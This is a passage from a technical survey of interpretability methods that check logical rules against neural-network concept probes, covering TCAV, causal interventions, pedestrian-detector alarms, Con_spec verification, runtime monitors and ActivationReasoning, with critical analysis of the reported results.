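Three small networks illustrate the difference from a truth degree. As in the earlier example of zebras on grass, each has a neuron *s* for stripes and a neuron *g* for grass. Both neurons have activation 1 on every zebra photograph in the collection and 0 on every other photograph. The stripe probe depends only on *s* and makes no mistakes. Each network computes zebra(*x*) by applying a sigmoid to its score.

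| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebra" score | 6*s* − 3 | 6*g* − 3 | 12 · min(*s*, 0.5) − 3 |
| zebra(*x*) on zebra photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| zebra(*x*) on other photographs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "If striped, then zebra" on zebra photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TCAV score for stripes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra(*x*) on zebra photographs after setting *s* to 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

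No formula over "striped" and "zebra" can distinguish these networks on this collection, because their predicates have the same values on every photograph. The TCAV score distinguishes A from B, which ignores stripes. But the score is misleading for C, where more stripes make no difference once *s* has passed 0.5 but removing them changes the label.

A concept can also get a high TCAV score without being present in the pictures. Kim and colleagues got a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, which their consistency check with retrained vectors filtered out. Zebras have no dots, so the query "if zebra, then dotted" would have scored low on the zebra pictures if the probe worked.

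TCAV is very coarse at the layer before the classifier. GoogLeNet computes the "zebra" score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the derivative along a concept vector *v* is the dot product of the zebra weights with *v*, which is the same for every picture. The TCAV score for any one concept vector can therefore only be 0 or 1. TCAV is more informative at earlier layers, where the derivative can differ between pictures.

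Kim and colleagues' caption experiment gave some evidence that TCAV tracks what a network uses. Their four networks still recognised cabs without the captions, so they must have relied on the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks whose training captions had been less reliable. The TCAV scores for the picture showed the same pattern. Where captions were always correct, a query on the training pictures could not have shown whether the network used the picture or the caption. Given perfect probes, "if the picture shows a cucumber, the label is cucumber" and "if the caption says cucumber, the label is cucumber" would have had the same truth degree.

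A fuzzy formula's logic does not show whether the network uses the concepts in it, though Wagner objects that TCAV scores do not follow a logic. Co-occurrence can also be measured without fuzzy logic. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) scores two concepts by dividing the number of examples in which a classifier detects both by the number in which it detects either. If 50 pictures show striped horse-like animals, 100 show plain horses and 450 show other striped things, the score is 50/600, or about 0.08. Adding pictures that show neither concept, such as plain teapots, does not raise it. The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish "horse-like things are striped" (true of 50 in 150) from "striped things are horse-like" (true of 50 in 500).

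### From a high score to "because of the stripes"

The argument from the zebra query to a claim about mechanism has four steps:

1. The probes for "striped" and "horse-like" are accurate.
2. The formula has a high truth degree on these pictures.
3. So the network labels striped, horse-like animals as zebras.
4. So it does this because they are striped.

The user can check the probes on held-out pictures and compute the truth degree. To support the claim about labels, the set must also contain enough striped, horse-like animals, including some that are not zebras. In ImageNet, nearly all such animals are zebras, so any classifier that recognises zebras well will satisfy the formula, whether it relies on their coats, their upright manes or the grassland behind them. On such pictures, the query mostly confirms that GoogLeNet recognises zebras, which its ordinary accuracy would also show.

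The quagga is a better test because it is striped and horse-like but not black and white. However, the test uses only one picture, and quaggas also had upright manes, as zebras do. A user could add photographs of horses in striped rugs, or paint stripes onto photographs of plain horses. If the classifier labelled the painted versions as zebras and the originals as horses, the stripes would have caused the change.

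The last step fails even if the formula is completely true and the probes are perfect. Networks A and B both label every striped animal in the collection as a zebra, but B does so because of the grass. A larger collection of the same kind would not help. The journal version, *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, says that users should accept first-order logic as a relevant approximation of the processes at play in the network. For B, the formula closely approximates the labels but wrongly describes how the network produces them.

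The claim about labels is enough for a user who only wants to know whether a classifier follows a rule on pictures like those in the test set. On other kinds of pictures, the mechanism matters too. Network A would still recognise a zebra in a stable, while B would miss it and would label a cow in a meadow as a zebra.

### Changing the activations

To test the claim about mechanism, the user can change the activations and see what happens to the output. One way is to remove the part of the activations that lies along the stripe direction. If *a* is the list of activations for a zebra photograph, the user replaces it with

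$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

and runs the rest of the network. At the layer before the classifier, where the "zebra" score is a weighted sum with weights *u*, the score falls by exactly (*v* · *a*)(*u* · *v*). If these factors are 2 and 1.5, it falls by 3. At earlier layers the user has to run the network to find out. The test needs two comparisons: removing a random direction, which should have little effect, and reading the horse-like probe again, which should give the same answer as before. Otherwise the change may simply have damaged the activations.

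Another way, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts objects. The network correctly counted two objects in one picture and one in another. Copying the extra object's activations from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only when they were copied in early layers. In later layers, the activations at that place in the image no longer determined the count. A user could similarly copy the stripe component of the activations from a run on a zebra photograph into a run on a plain horse and check whether the label changes.

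Experiments of this kind often find that a network does not use the information a probe can detect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could detect the nesting depth at each position, yet removing the directions the probes had found barely affected the network's performance. Performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a single attention link that gave the network access to the most recent unclosed bracket. These networks had only two layers, so the result may not apply to large ones. But *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that what probes can detect often differs from what affects the output in larger networks too, including vision transformers and language models. To change how a language model responded to an attribute of its user,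 researchers had to intervene at a later layer than the one where probes detected the attribute best.

In other cases, the probe's direction does matter. For a vision transformer with 768 numbers per image patch, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports that removing one direction, which a probe had found for depth (distance from the camera), raised the error of depth estimates by 165%. Removing any other direction raised it by less than 1%. A similar experiment for the zebra question would have to measure the effect on the classifier's own label.

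The result of an intervention can also be misleading. If the stripe direction partly encodes grass, removing it removes both, and the "zebra" score may fall because of the grass. If the score doesn't change, the network may represent stripes along several directions and use the ones that remain. The changed activations may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces, so the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Comparing the result with that of painted horses would help, since the two methods have different weaknesses.

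### Does the network represent "striped horse"?

A formula combines "striped" and "horse-like" outside the network. The network might also have a separate representation of striped horses, or it might represent only the two parts. One test is to train a single probe on the conjunction and compare it with the formula. The positive examples would be striped horse-like animals, and the negatives would be plain horses, striped shirts and other pictures.

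This probe can succeed even if the network has not combined the concepts. Suppose a layer has one neuron for stripes and one for horse-like animals, each either 0 or 1. A linear probe with weights (10, 10) and constant −15 combines them itself, giving 0.99 to pictures with both and at most 0.01 to all others. No linear probe can compute "striped or horse-like, but not both" from these two neurons. If a linear probe on some layer succeeds on that target, the layer must contain some combination of the two concepts, though the user should check that an untrained copy of the network doesn't do as well.

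*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) examined the relation between parts and wholes using artificial images. Its 18 classes had invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for example, has smooth ovals in a horizontal row. The study tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on large collections, and used linear classifiers on each network's final activations to detect the parts and name the class.

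The parts were easy to detect with probes. A layout probe trained on only three classes, all with the same shape and edges, was still about 75% accurate on other classes, and probes trained on more classes did better. When Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction for one part, the probes could no longer detect that part but could usually still detect the others.

The networks failed the test of use. After shape was removed, the classifier should have confused classes that differed only in shape, but in all five networks it still distinguished them far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent the composite as a separate concept, and that the classifier uses this representation instead of the parts. They also acknowledge that some information about the parts may have remained, because they removed only the most prominent direction for each part. Removing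 more directions made the classifier worse at everything, including the parts they had meant to preserve.

Lovering and Pavlick then compared two ways of detecting a composite at every layer: combining the outputs of the probes for its parts, much as a formula does, and training a classifier directly on the 18 classes. Their accuracies were similar, with the direct classifier often slightly ahead, and the composites became detectable only after their parts. This fits the idea that the network builds composites from parts. But for most of the networks, the two methods made different mistakes on individual images until the last layer. Two classifiers that are each right on 65 of 100 images can both be right on as few as 30, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Lovering and Pavlick consider the result inconclusive, because two classifiers that both guess will also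 disagree. A query about striped horses should likewise be compared with a conjunction probe image by image.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, asked whether the vector for a composite concept is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts:

$$R(\text{small and white}) = w_1 R(\text{small}) + w_2 R(\text{white}), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0.$$

The vector for each concept was the average of the activations of labelled examples. A composite concept, such as a coloured shape, was then predicted from how closely each example matched the vectors for the concepts that make it up. Success was measured by average precision, which is 1 if every example of the composite ranks above all others. The predictions were nearly perfect for simple coloured shapes and reached 0.81 for the size and colour of birds, where random vectors scored 0.45. For true and false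 statements on different topics, they reached only 0.63, against 0.46 for random vectors. Concepts of different kinds, such as colour and shape, had nearly perpendicular vectors and combined well.

Detecting the parts well did not guarantee that their concept vectors would combine to detect the whole. One automatic method found concepts for the coloured shapes with an average AUC of 0.91, but its average precision on the composites was only 0.78. In an example from Stein and colleagues with red and blue cubes and spheres, each concept vector identifies its own pictures perfectly, but the sum of "red" and "blue" points to red spheres. A weighted sum also differs from "and", because a picture that matches "striped" very strongly and "horse-like" not at all can score as high as one that matches both moderately. The results of Stein and colleagues show that CLIP's representations of some parts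 and wholes are related in a regular way, but they did not test whether CLIP uses the parts to compute the whole.

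## Checking rules on vision models

If the images that break a rule are often ones the network gets wrong, the rule can flag likely errors on new images without needing their correct labels, even if it does not explain how the network works. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this on pedestrian detectors by scoring a rule on thousands of photographs. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried to prove that a rule holds for every input in a region, including untested ones.

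### From body parts to an alarm

The rule of Schwalbe and colleagues is that a body part belongs to a person. For a pixel *p*, they write it as

$$F(p) = \text{bodypart}(p) \rightarrow \exists q:\ \text{person}(q) \wedge \text{near}(p, q),$$

where "bodypart" means "eye or arm or wrist or leg or ankle". If the rule fails, the detector has probably missed someone, such as a pedestrian who shows only an arm from behind a parked car.

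Schwalbe and colleagues tested two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size of Mask R-CNN. Both were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, so they filled each person box with its score to get a value for "person" at every pixel. For body parts, they used concept masks enlarged to the size of the image.

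The predicate "near" can allow for masks that spill outside the person's box. One version decreases smoothly with the distance *d* between two pixels:

$$\text{near}(p, q) = e^{-d^2 / (2\sigma^2)}.$$

In preliminary tests, this version clearly improved the alarm but needed a lot of memory. The main experiments therefore used a simpler version in which only the pixel itself counts as near, which reduces the rule to "if bodypart(*p*), then person(*p*)".

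The alarm at a pixel is 1 − *F*(*p*). The method uses the strong implication because the residuated one produced many false alarms where both sides of the implication had small values. Suppose a pixel has 0.4 for "arm", 0.3 for "wrist", 0 for the other parts and 0.1 for "person". The Boolean version rounds every value at 0.5 before applying the rule, so all of these become 0.

| Logic | bodypart | Alarm |
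|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the product and Łukasiewicz versions raise the alarm for this pixel and the other two do not.

To get one alarm value for a whole image, they average the pixel alarms in every window of 33 × 33 pixels and take the highest average. The window is about as tall as a typical head in the test images, and a single faulty pixel adds less than 0.001 to the average.

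They judge the alarm against the labelled person boxes. A pixel counts as missed if it lies in a labelled box but not in a detected one, and an image counts as faulty if at least half the pixels in some window are missed. By this definition, 27.7% of the images were faulty. With a one-pixel window, 95% would have been faulty, because detected boxes rarely match the labels exactly. An image can therefore count as faulty because a detected box is too small, even if the detector found every person.

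### How well the alarm worked

For single pixels, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for both detectors in every version of the rule, so a missed pixel had a higher alarm than another pixel about five times in six. Many of these comparisons are easy because much of a photograph is background without anything like a body part. However, the rule cannot flag a missed torso, because none of the five concepts covers it.

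The AUC was lower for whole images. The table also gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty images that raise an alarm). "Best F1" is the F1 score at the cut-off that maximises it.

| Logic | Mask R-CNN: AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | EfficientDet: AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
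| Boolean, calibrated | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Product | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.466 | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.751 |
| Product, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. However, the best F1 scores appear only slightly higher than those of an alarm that goes off for every image. Such an alarm has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of faulty images. For Mask R-CNN, 27.7% of images are faulty, so the constant alarm has an F1 of 0.43, compared with a best score of 0.47. EfficientDet makes more errors, which raises the F1 of any alarm. Its other scores are consistent with nearly 60% of images being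 faulty, in which case the constant alarm would have an F1 of about 0.74, compared with a best score of 0.755.

The rule is more useful when only the strongest alarms count. For EfficientDet, one setting caught at least 10% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 0.95. A safety system couldn't rely on a rule that catches so few, but it suits a developer who wants a short list of failures to inspect. In the images with the worst scores, Schwalbe and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object hid the middle of a person, and confused features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. A developer could add training pictures of partly hidden people in response.

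They also averaged the rule's truth value over all pixels and images to compare the detectors. With calibrated Łukasiewicz logic, Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.975. Both scores are close to 1 because the rule is vacuously true of most pixels, but every version they tried gave a higher score to Mask R-CNN, which is also the more accurate detector.

A second rule, "a person should have a body part", tests for the opposite error, in which the detector reports a person who is not there. These false detections made up 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. The calibrated Boolean version of the rule reached an AUC of 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.99 for EfficientDet, but its best F1 scores were only 0.23 and 0.12. Correct detections are so much more common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are real errors.

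### What fuzziness and calibration contributed

At the default cut-off of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 rose from 0.42 with the Boolean rule to 0.59 with calibrated Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic. When each version used its best cut-off, the gap shrank to 0.006, so most of the gain came from a default that suited the Boolean rule badly.

The likely explanation is that the concept masks overlap poorly with the marked body parts. With the best cut-off for each concept, the overlap score in EfficientDet ranged from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes. At a cut-off of 0.5, the ankle score fell to 0.06, which suggests that many correct detections have values below 0.5. The Boolean rule discards these values, while the Łukasiewicz "or" adds them up, as in the example of the arm and wrist. Lowering the Boolean cut-off recovers many of the same detections.

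For the first rule, fuzzy logic kept a small advantage of 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. For the second rule, the calibrated Boolean version had a higher best F1 on EfficientDet than the fuzzy versions, at 0.12 against 0.08. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the benefit of fuzziness as considerable when a user cannot tune the cut-off, for instance because there are no labelled images. This is a narrower claim than saying that rounding graded truth values destroys important information.

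Calibrating the concept models also had a small effect. It raised EfficientDet's F1 at the default cut-off by 0.035 with Łukasiewicz logic and by 0.023 with the product, but slightly lowered it with the Boolean rule. It barely changed Mask R-CNN's results.

The choice of training penalty mattered more. Body parts cover few pixels, so developers often use a penalty that gives those pixels extra weight. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group. This error averaged 0.15 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.88 with a version that balanced concept pixels against the rest. Their calibration method reduced the 0.88 only to 0.77. Balancing trains the probe as if a rare concept were common, which makes it overconfident.

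### When a broken rule is not an error

Schwalbe and colleagues caution that a rule can be broken even when the detector is right, for example because the concept model mistook a branch for an arm. They also warn that rules can reflect their writers' assumptions about anatomy, so a rule that requires certain limbs could lead to unfair safety guarantees for people without them. The alarm needs no labels once it is running, but testing its reliability does require them, and the test results apply only to images like those tested.

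A satisfied rule is also weak evidence that the detector is right. The body-part masks and the person boxes both depend on the same network's activations. If heavy rain keeps a pedestrian from registering in those activations, both the arm and the person may go undetected, and the rule is vacuously true. The alarm covers only cases where the network detects a body part but misses the person. Schwalbe and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler alarm based on the detector's confidence, so their results do not show how many errors the rule finds that such an alarm would miss.

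Noisy concepts also limit systems built to apply rules directly. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026), a benchmark of logical rules over COCO images, reports that direct access to object counts did not help models much on rules that depend on counting, because the counts were too noisy. On two rules where overall accuracy was highest, accuracy on the hard negative images was still close to chance.

### Writing a specification in Con_spec

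Mangal and colleagues express rules in a language called Con_spec, which has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(truck) means that the classifier's label is "truck", and wheels > ears means that the network's representation of the image matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears". Users join these with "and", "or" and "not". The result is always true or false, with no degrees in between. A typical specification is

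$$\text{predict(truck)} \rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

A classifier that satisfies the rule has, in the paper's words, the "right" reasons for its label. Comparing two concepts means the user does not have to choose a cut-off score for "wheels", but it assumes that scores for different concepts are on the same scale.

The scores come from CLIP. For each concept, Mangal and colleagues insert its name into dozens of captions, such as "a blurry photo of a ...", and average CLIP's vectors for them. This gives a direction *q* for the concept. To compare it with the classifier's own vector *w* for an image, they learn a translation from *w* to CLIP's space:

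$$z = Mw + d.$$

The matrix *M* and the constant vector *d* minimise the average squared distance between the translated vector and CLIP's own vector for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between *z* and *q*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The experiment used ResNet18 and RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, such as trucks, cats and frogs. The translation reproduced about 79% of the variance of CLIP's vectors on test images. RIVAL10 also has labels for 18 attributes, and an attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 expected comparisons, such as wheels > ears. The ten classes have 522 comparisons in total.

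To validate the concept scores, Mangal and colleagues measured how often each comparison held on test images of its class. For trucks, each comparison held on a consistently high share of images, except for those involving "text". They take this as evidence that the scores match human understanding and that the translation works.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that ResNet18 itself represents wheels. Suppose a classifier's vector contained only the class of the picture, with no information about its parts. The best translation would map every truck's vector to the average of CLIP's vectors for trucks. That average probably matches "wheels" better than "ears", so the comparison would hold for every truck even if the classifier had never detected a wheel. Trucks with hidden wheels would make a better test. If the comparison held for only a low share of trucks, either the classifier or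 the translation could be the cause.

### Proving a specification

The label and the concept scores depend on the image only through the vector *w*, so Mangal and colleagues leave the encoder, which turns pixels into *w*, out of the proof. They need only the classifier's last layer, the translation and the concept directions.

They first choose a region of possible vectors, usually a box that gives each of the 512 numbers in *w* a lower and an upper limit. They then use a solver to search the box for a vector that the classifier labels "truck" even though "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". ResNet18's last layer is linear, and the length of *z* cancels out of the comparison, so the conditions are linear inequalities that the solver can handle in seconds. If no such vector exists, the specification holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the solver returns the vector that violates the specification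 most and the size of the violation.

Proving a specification for every vector in a box is harder than testing it on individual photographs. Suppose *w* has two numbers, the strengths of "wheels" and "ears", and the classifier outputs "truck" whenever the first is at least 0.5. Three truck photographs have the vectors (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5). In the smallest box around them, wheels is at least 0.6 and ears is at most 0.5, so wheels > ears holds everywhere. A fourth photograph at (0.9, 0.8) also satisfies the specification, but it stretches the box to include (0.6, 0.8), which violates the specification by 0.2. The proof then fails because of a vector that belongs to none of the four photographs, even though all four pass.

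With 512 numbers, a box includes far more combinations of this kind. Mangal and colleagues attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images, and tried three kinds of box for ResNet18. The largest enclosed every image the classifier labelled as a truck. Limiting it to correctly labelled images reduced the violations. Splitting the images into groups with similar neuron patterns, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, reduced them further. Three of these boxes satisfied every specification, but each contained only one vector, so a proof establishes no more than testing that vector would.

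They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier. The box allowed each number to vary around its class average by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample to every specification, even in the smallest box, and the violations grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the box grew.

These boxes may also exclude the images they are meant to describe. If the 512 numbers were independent and each followed a bell curve, only about one image in 20 billion would have all of them within 2 standard deviations of the average. The numbers in real vectors are correlated, so the true share could be much higher, but the calculation shows that a box can admit unrealistic combinations and still exclude most real images. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the properties hold only in small regions, and that nobody yet knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.

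### What a score, a proof and a counterexample guarantee

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), including Schwalbe, instead start from a real image and search for a small change to its pixels that makes a rule false.

| Method | If the rule passes | If the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring test images | It holds on these images, to the measured degree | A real image breaks it |
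| Proof over a region | It holds for every image whose vector lies in the region | Some vector breaks it, perhaps one that no image produces |
| Search near an image | The search found no counterexample, though one may exist | A particular altered image breaks it |

Unlike a score, a proof rules out even rare exceptions inside its region. To learn whether the proof covers a new photograph, the user still has to run the encoder and check that the photograph's vector lies in the region. None of the methods corrects a bad concept predicate, so if the direction for "wheels" actually picks out roads, a proof about "wheels" will really be about roads.

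For the search, Dankworth and colleagues compute a rule's truth degree with Gödel operators and follow its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower that degree. Adversarial attacks make small changes to an image to fool a classifier, normally by changing the label it assigns. The search can also break a rule without changing the label. For "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign", it can keep the label "stop sign" and make the probe for "octagonal" stop responding. An attack designed only to change the label would miss this inconsistency.

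The inconsistency may be in the probe rather than the classifier, since the altered pixels could have fooled the probe alone. The changes were also large. Each pixel could shift by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit of 8/255 that is common for photographs. Such a counterexample shows that the classifier and probe can be made to disagree, but it doesn't show that they would disagree in actual driving.

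Dankworth and colleagues took more care over correlated concepts. Among real traffic signs, only stop signs are octagonal, so a probe for octagons could respond to the word "STOP" instead. They trained their probes on 7,227 artificial signs that freely combined shapes, colours and symbols, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. They see a related weakness in Con_spec, because CLIP may not distinguish visually similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon". They add that Con_spec uses only one late layer, although earlier layers may represent simple shapes more clearly.

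They use their counterexamples mainly for retraining, and they do not judge the result by how many rules a network satisfies. In one experiment, they added a small coloured rectangle to every traffic sign, with a different colour for each class, so a classifier could identify the sign from the rectangle. If its probes never detected "red" or "octagonal", the rule about red octagons would be vacuously true, and the classifier would score as fully satisfying a rule it did not use.

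### Monitoring a classifier with concept comparisons

Several members of the Con_spec group have since moved from proofs to statistics. Their paper *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same classifier, translation and 18 concepts. For each image, they record which of the 18 × 18 possible comparisons hold. They then average these records over many images to build a profile of a class, such as correctly labelled trucks.

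They first used CLIP to find where ResNet18's errors arise. ResNet18 mislabelled 163 of about 5,000 test images, and CLIP labelled 145 of those correctly. For each of the 145, they translated ResNet18's vector into CLIP's space and had CLIP classify it. They attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder if CLIP now gave a wrong label (61 cases) and to its last layer otherwise (84 cases).

They tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the last layer. But when they damaged only one block inside the encoder, it attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the last layer. The method therefore correctly locates some encoder faults but attributes others to the last layer, so the split between 61 and 84 is uncertain.

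The run-time monitor compares a new image's record with two profiles for the predicted class, one from correct predictions and one from faulty ones. It raises an alarm if the record is closer to the profile from faulty predictions. Hu and colleagues built the profiles from three quarters of the test images and evaluated the monitor on the rest.

| Type of fault | Faulty images flagged | Good images passed |
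|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack: PGD, limit on each pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial attack: FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Adversarial attack: PGD, limit on total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The third attack barely affected ResNet18, which still labelled 96.3% of the altered images correctly, so the monitor had few errors to find. The last row is more troubling, because Hu and colleagues claim in their introduction that the monitor detects both adversarial and misclassified images with about 80% accuracy. The results for separate classes are much better, with the monitor flagging at least half the errors in every class. No average of those figures can be as low as 16.3%, so the total must come from a different calculation or contain a mistake. The class figures also rest on few errors, since a quarter of 163 is about four per class.

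If the totals are right, the monitor would flag about 7 of the 41 errors in the evaluation set and about 59 of the roughly 1,200 correct predictions, so roughly one flag in ten would be an actual error.

Running CLIP alongside the classifier and raising an alarm whenever their labels differ would do far better. On the full test set, this would catch at least 145 of ResNet18's 163 errors. CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% implies about 60 mistakes. ResNet18 also got 18 of those images wrong, so about 42 alarms would be false. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow for this, whereas their monitor needs only the translation and the stored profiles.

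## Rules over the activations of language models

A classifier like GoogLeNet produces one list of activations per layer for each photograph, but a language model produces one per layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe for "making a threat" therefore returns 200 truth degrees for a reply of 200 tokens, and the user has to combine them before evaluating a formula about the whole reply.

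The right way to combine a probe's responses to individual tokens depends on the concept. A mention of a bridge occurs at one place in the text, but sarcasm and threats often depend on a whole passage. For example, "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop" is a threat, although none of its words is threatening. A probe for "bridge" might therefore respond strongly to one token, while a probe for "sarcasm" might respond moderately to all of them.

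| Reply of 200 tokens | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Bridge": 0.95 at one token, 0.02 at the rest | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| "Sarcasm": 0.4 at every token | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A user who takes the maximum with a cut-off of 0.5 will find the bridge but miss the sarcasm, while taking the mean with a cut-off of 0.3 will give the opposite result.

The user also has to decide where "and" applies. "A threat about taxes" could mean either of these:

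$$\exists t:\ \text{threat}(t) \wedge \text{tax}(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (\exists t:\ \text{threat}(t)) \wedge (\exists u:\ \text{tax}(u)).$$

The formula on the left requires both concepts at the same token. The formula on the right accepts a reply that mentions unpaid taxes in its first sentence and arrest in its third, but it also accepts one that explains a tax form and later quotes a threat from a novel.

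### From features to conclusions

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects concepts in a language model's activations and applies logical rules to them. The system builds its concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are directions in the model's activations, and treats a feature's strength at a token as evidence for a concept.

They tested the system on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Gemma 2 9B from Google, with lists of about 262,000 and 131,000 features. A concept can have one of three representations:

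- A single feature. The system picks the one whose average strength differs most between tokens labelled with the concept and all other tokens.
- Several features. It takes the features with the largest differences and computes a weighted average of their strengths.
- A small decision tree, which tests one feature after another and returns a probability. A tree for "hate" can require both a slur and a demeaning stereotype, and exclude educational uses of the same words.

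The tree is already a small logical formula, so some of the logic may be inside the concept rather than in the rules the user reads.

Each concept *c* has a threshold τ. If *a*(*c*, *t*) is its score at token *t*, the system computes its evidence at that token and over the whole text as

$$A_{\text{local}}(c, t) = \max\bigl(a(c,t) - \tau_c,\ 0\bigr), \qquad A_{\text{global}}(c) = \max\bigl(\text{mean}_t\, a(c,t) - \tau_c,\ 0\bigr).$$

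Where labels are available, the system chooses the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the share of concept tokens it detects and the share of other tokens it ignores. This measure does not account for how rare a concept is. Suppose both shares are 99% and one token in 1,000 refers to a bridge. Out of 100,000 tokens, the system will detect 99 of the 100 bridge tokens and wrongly flag 999 others, so only 9% of its detections will be right.

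The user writes the rules, for example

$$\text{bridge} \wedge \text{San Francisco} \wedge \text{USA} \rightarrow \text{Golden Gate Bridge}.$$

Before applying the rules, the system converts the evidence for each concept to true or false. If the evidence for "bridge" is 0.9 at some token, "bridge" becomes true, just as it would if the evidence were 0.01. In a process called forward chaining, a solver then applies every rule whose conditions are true, adds the conclusions to the list of true statements, and repeats until nothing new follows. The solver marks "Golden Gate Bridge" as true and keeps no record of how weak the evidence for "San Francisco" was.

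The rule lets a user query a concept that has no feature in the autoencoder. However, it gives the wrong result for the Bay Bridge, which is also in San Francisco. The error is in the user's rule, so better detection would not remove it.

Features also introduce errors, such as absorption, in which the feature for a general property fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured absorption using features for the first letter of a word and found that it increases as the autoencoder gets wider and sparser. If a feature for famous landmarks absorbed "bridge", the rule could fail on the Golden Gate Bridge.

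Once the solver has finished, the system can push the model towards the conclusion by adding a direction to its activations. With *v* as the direction for the conclusion, scaled to length 1, the activations *h* become

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, v,$$

where α sets the strength of the push. The model's weights stay the same.

### Four tests of ActivationReasoning

PrOntoQA tests deduction with invented words. In one of its problems, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The task is to determine whether "Alex is not fast" is true. The answer takes five steps, or hops, from "lempus" to "not fast".

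Helff and colleagues created Rail2Country, in which the model reads a description of a train and names the country whose flag has the colours of the train's cars. One version uses the colours' names, and the other replaces some of them with comparisons such as "like a tomato". ProverQA has more natural language and three possible answers: true, false and uncertain.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Sampled reasoning" means that a version of the model trained to follow instructions wrote out its reasoning four times and gave the most frequent answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small model trained to reason at length before it answers.

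| Model | PrOntoQA, 1 hop | PrOntoQA, 5 hops | Trains, named colours | Trains, comparisons | ProverQA, easy | ProverQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 8B, sampled reasoning | 92.4 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 8B, ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 92.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 9B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.8 |
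| Gemma 9B, sampled reasoning | 96.9 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 49.6 |
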